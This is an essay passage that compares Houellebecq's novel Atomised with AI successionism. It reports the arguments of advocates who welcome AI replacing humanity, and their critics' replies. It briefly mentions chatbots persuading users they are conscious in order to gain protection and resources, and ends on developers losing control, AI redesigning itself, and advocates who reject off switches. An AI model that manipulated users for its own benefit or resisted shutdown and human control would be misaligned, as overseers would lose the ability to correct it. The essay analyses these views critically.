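The narrator of *Atomised* deserves some credit for admitting that occasional acts of violence continue, which a propagandist might have left out. The narrator also calls the humans' meekness surprising and says only that they were "perhaps" relieved. These details make it more believable that there was no massacre, but they are much weaker evidence that people agreed to be replaced.

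### Falling births and conquest

A defender of the succession could drop the claim that humanity consented and argue instead that replacement through falling births wrongs far fewer people than conquest does. Conquerors kill people who want to live and would have lived for decades more. In *Atomised* the remaining humans live out their lives, and the children they do not have cannot be wronged because they never exist.

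This is a strong argument, and it holds even if the narrator has exaggerated how cheerful everyone was. But people who wanted their families, languages or faiths to continue are still wronged, because they lose something important without having agreed to it. The last generation may also grow old with no younger humans to look after it. In *The Possibility of an Island*, Houellebecq imagines a future in which large numbers of old people die every summer in hospitals and retirement homes for lack of care, and the public is no longer indignant about it.

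Much also depends on why the birth rate falls, which the narrator of *Atomised* reports without explaining. If couples lose interest in raising children, it is hard to say whom they wrong. It is a different matter if a campaign has persuaded them that any child of theirs would be defective and born into a world meant for others. The "departures" in the later novel are suicides rather than executions, but once nearly everyone leaves at sixty, a healthy person of sixty-five must need some courage to stay. Having children in the last decades of *Atomised* might be similarly difficult, even if no law forbids it.

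## The novel beside AI successionism

Hubczejak's campaign now has a real counterpart. A small but well-placed group of AI researchers, investors and writers argue that humanity should welcome a successor, which they expect to be a machine.

### What successionists believe

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "worthy successor", his term for an AI so capable and morally valuable that humans should want it to take over. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella called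 him brave and told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Faggella thinks consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compares it to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and experience kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine, he thinks we should let it. This is a version of the impersonal view, since it doesn't matter to Faggella who has the valuable experiences.

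Some of his guests were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going by extending life or uploading minds to computers. Others were posthumanists in the sense common in the AI debate, and wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind. A biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution. The biologist accepted that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived. He said that because AIs have learned from human writing, the human spirit would in some sense live on.

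These ideas are older than the current AI boom. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who published *Mind Children* in 1988, regards future machines as humanity's offspring. Richard Sutton, who won computer science's highest prize, the Turing Award, in 2025, makes a similar comparison. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA.

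Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He argues from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and that people should speed this process up by building advanced AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if his physics is right, the conclusion does not follow, because a natural tendency, such as iron's tendency to rust, does not give people a duty to promote it.

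In an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2026), a writer named Lê says that the British philosopher Nick Land finds joy in the prospect that nothing human will survive the near future. Land cares about knowledge of reality, however inhuman, and not about making people's lives better. According to Lê, humans can contribute to such a future only by getting out of its way.

It is hard to tell how many people hold such views. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks that few do, but that they are in positions of great influence. Samuel agrees that they are influential and says the view is no longer fringe. She also thinks most people would reject it, which is surely right, although this is an impression rather than a survey result. The symposium does not show how common the view is in the AI industry either, since Faggella chose the guests.

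### The opponents

Samuel's main objection is that value is always value to someone. Humans matter to humans, and there is no cosmic judge to rank them below a machine. This argument is close to the person-affecting view, but it does not settle what humans should become. Samuel is dissatisfied with defenders of humanity who treat its present form as fixed. Her example is *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical in which Pope Leo calls on people to remain "profoundly human". She points out that farming changed the shape of our jaws and that technology will go on changing us. She wants a new humanism for deciding which changes to accept and which to refuse.

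She also worries about the politics of successionism. Several of the rich men who have embraced it want to escape democratic government by founding colonies in space or privately run cities on Earth, and they have good relations with the Trump administration.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) tries to explain why successionism might spread, and mostly leaves aside whether it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that minds much more powerful than ours would be hard to control. They keep building it anyway, and almost nobody wants to think of themselves as a villain. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, fear being on the wrong side of history, and find all this hard to reconcile with their belief that technology makes life better.

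Kulveit draws on a theory in which the brain constantly tries to reduce its prediction errors and the conflicts among its beliefs. People readily adopt an idea that relieves such a conflict and pass it on, whether or not it is true. Successionism relieves several conflicts because it lets AI developers believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good even without humans. Its supporters can build it mostly from older ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the extension of moral concern to new groups, faith in unstoppable progress and the Italian Futurists' admiration for strength. Kulveit adds that chatbots may help spread the idea, since those that persuade users they are conscious can gain protection and resources.

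One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write much the same post about people who fear AI. Kulveit conceded that he should have used several examples, and said he had similar concerns about the spread of AI doom. The objection is a good one, because a comforting belief can be true, and Kulveit supports his account with quotations from successionists, not with any measurement of their distress. He also expects the tension to grow as people get closer to powerful AI, in time and in their social circles. The guest list in New York fits that expectation. Moravec fits it less well, because although he worked on robots, he wrote decades before anyone was close to powerful AI.

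Kulveit does argue directly against successionism in an appendix. He thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before considering any handover. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he expects successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. He also accuses them of defending the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then behaving as if they had shown that the kinds likely to happen soon would be good.

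### Who has used Houellebecq's fiction

Kulveit does not mention Houellebecq, and no successionist or opponent of successionism appears to have based an argument on *Atomised*. Ben Pantrey instead uses the novel, in an essay for Cassandra Voices, to begin a discussion of how the Christian idea of the apocalypse survives in contemporary debates. Malone is interested in how Houellebecq's fiction reflects the fact that humans are now altering the whole planet. Morrey explains the purpose of his book in its last chapter, *Humanity and its Aftermath*. He thinks Houellebecq helps us consider what being human means when science explains our behaviour much as it explains that of other animals, and when we may soon be able to alter our genes.

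Philosophers and theorists who write about posthuman futures have sometimes preferred Houellebecq's later novel, *The Possibility of an Island*, to *Atomised*. Alonso (2020) builds a philosophical article around it, *Una posibilidad posthumana*. Rosenthal (2023), in *Anthropocene Afterlives*, uses it to criticise transhumanist and posthumanist stories, and argues that critics must take the immortality of its hero, Daniel, seriously before they can imagine a better response. Rosenthal calls such stories speciesist, meaning that they unjustly favour one species over others. Google co-founder Larry Page made the same charge against Elon Musk in 2015, but because Musk did not want digital minds to take over.

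The novel and the AI debate share an intellectual ancestor in the biologist Julian Huxley, Aldous's elder brother. Azoulai quotes the scene in which Michel takes down a book Julian published in 1931 and says it already contains all the ideas about genetic control and the improvement of species, including our own, that Aldous put into *Brave New World* a year later. Julian later popularised the word "transhumanism".

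### Houellebecq on conscious machines

Houellebecq discussed conscious machines in *Public Enemies* (2008), his published correspondence with the philosopher Bernard-Henri Lévy. Lévy had argued that human beings have a special dignity because God created them. According to Morrey, Houellebecq rejected this, arguing that humans differ from other living things only in degree and that all of them are stages in evolution. If machines became conscious in the fairly near future, they would simply be another stage.

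This sounds much like Page's description of digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution. But Page also called that step desirable, which Houellebecq did not. A later stage of evolution is not better because it is later, and Houellebecq counts cockroaches as a stage too. His remark rules out the religious reply to successionists, and he offers no other. In the same letter he admits that his atheist friends' political commitments baffle him, because he cannot see what they are founded on. He seems to have said little about AI since.

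An earlier Houellebecq text, from the 1990s, is relevant to Kulveit's theory. It describes a few thousand French technicians who were then setting the standards for worldwide information networks. Some had a flattering story about their work, that human beings reach their full potential by being connected to as many others as possible, but most just did their jobs without any story. If the same is true of AI developers, successionism may matter less than Kulveit fears, because companies can build a successor to humanity without anyone believing in successionism.

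### A successor of flesh or of silicon

Neither side in the AI debate appears to have compared its case with *Atomised* in any detail, but the novel and AI successionism have enough in common to make their differences useful. Besnier's (2023) definition of posthumanism covers both. He treats it as the last stage of transhumanism, the hope that by enhancing humanity we will eventually create another living species, or even something other than life, to replace us.

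Djerzinski's followers create another living species, with skin, nerves, sexual pleasure and a genetic code descended from ours. An AI has none of these, which is why successionists rely so heavily on comparing AIs to children. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because having children doesn't normally prevent other people from having their own. In both *Atomised* and the successionists' future, the successors replace the sons and daughters people would have had.

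Machines have one clear advantage over the novel's new species, which is in space travel. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* argues that a body which needs oxygen, water and food will never reach another galaxy, and that even a trip to Mars is hard. The new species would probably have to stay near the Earth too. That would matter a great deal to Faggella, who wants the flame to travel, but it doesn't matter to Hubczejak, who wants to end loneliness.

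### Would anybody be there?

Readers of *Atomised* have little reason to doubt that the new beings are conscious, because one of them narrates the story and engineers made them by modifying humans, who were already conscious. There is serious doubt about whether AI successors would be conscious. Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, that existing AIs have nothing resembling these, and that minds made by deep learning may not need brain waves.

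Doubt about whether the successors would be conscious weakens the impersonal case for replacement. In the imaginary population of ten living people and ten successors, total welfare is 100 if humanity continues. If successors replace it, the living people contribute 40, and the successors add 200 if they are conscious and nothing if they are not. If *p* is the probability that they are conscious, the expected total is 40 + 200*p*, which is more than 100 only if *p* is above 0.3. Below that, someone who accepts the impersonal view and these numbers should prefer to keep humanity.

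The threshold falls quickly as the promised happiness rises. If each successor's welfare were 2,000 instead of 20, a probability just over 0.003 would be enough. Anyone who believes Faggella's talk of unimaginable bliss can therefore favour replacement even if they are very unsure that machines feel anything. But the calculation leaves out the option of waiting. Humans could study machine consciousness for a century and then hand over, but they could not reverse a handover to machines that turned out to feel nothing. Kulveit similarly warns that replacing humanity might irreversibly destroy things whose value we do not yet understand.

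Alexander would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model such as GPT are running, but he is not sure they would form a society rather than a hive mind. Hubczejak wants the whole new species to share one genetic code, so this would not worry him. A population of identical AIs might suit him, provided they could feel close to one another.

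Alexander's other tests include art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He thinks almost any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible, would lead an AI to study physics, but might not lead it to some of the other pursuits. The narrator of *Atomised* claims that the new species still pursues science and art, but with less urgency. A successionist could find this somewhat encouraging, since it suggests that creative work does not depend on human vanity, but a novel is weak evidence for that.

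### Less suffering or more value

Djerzinski's followers want to cure human loneliness, rivalry and mortality. Most successionists have a broader aim, whether intelligence, knowledge, moral value or the conversion of energy, and so they need a stronger case. Someone who wants to end suffering can point to people who are suffering now, while a successionist such as Faggella has to persuade those people to give way to a good that none of them will enjoy.

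Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity* ranges from environmentalists who welcome human extinction to transhumanists who want to enhance human beings. Treating these as two sides of one revolt is controversial, and Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls the symmetry false. The narrator of *Atomised* nevertheless combines the environmentalists' low opinion of humans with the transhumanists' confidence that technology can produce something better.

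The epilogue contains several of the ingredients that Kulveit lists, including insults to humanity, the sense that nothing can stop history and Hubczejak's talk of honour. These give Kulveit's readers another reason to distrust the narrator. But Kulveit's theory is about a belief that soothes distress caused by AI itself. It does not explain away the older suffering that Hubczejak promises to end, such as Bruno's misery, which began long before anybody proposed to replace him.

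Some opponents object to the kind of world a successor would leave. Compact's *Big Tech's War on Human Achievement* starts from the American politician Marco Rubio's description of communism as a world without courage, ambition or heroes, and applies it to the "ideology of technological succession" among AI entrepreneurs. The description seems to fit Houellebecq's new species better than the future Verdon wants, which is full of striving, so the same objection can't easily count against both.

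### Who decides, and who stays in control

In *Atomised* the succession follows an open campaign and takes decades. By contrast, a few companies are building AI, and Verdon wants them to go faster. Morrey's earlier doubts about biotechnology apply at least as well to AI. He was sceptical that governments would direct biotechnology for the public good, given the profits private firms could make from it and the quarrels it would provoke between economic libertarians and social conservatives.

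This difference helps the opponents. A UNESCO vote is already a weak basis for saying that humanity chose its own end, and a decision by a company's board would be weaker still. Successionists can fairly answer that Faggella argues for his position in public and invited a critic to speak. Most AI companies are also not trying to replace anyone, and according to Samuel they aim to align their systems with human values. Machines could also, in principle, take over as gradually as the biological successors in *Atomised*, with every living human looked after. A successionist who promised this would have a much better case than one who is at peace with a massacre.

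Keeping such a promise depends on how much control the makers have over what they make. Djerzinski's followers have remarkable control, because the genetic code they choose never mutates. AI developers have far less. They shape a system's behaviour through training and then test it, but a system that redesigned itself could drift a long way from what they intended. Some successionists welcome that. The biologist in New York wanted to take AI "off the leash", and Sutton dislikes the idea of an off switch.

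This attitude is difficult to combine with the demand for a worthy successor. Faggella's term implies a standard that an AI might fail to meet, so somebody would have to judge whether the AI had met it and be able to stop if it had not. Without that ability, humans would hand over to whatever the companies happened to produce. The Elohimites in *The Possibility of an Island* are in roughly this position when they pay for clones whose later generations abandon everything the sect hoped for.
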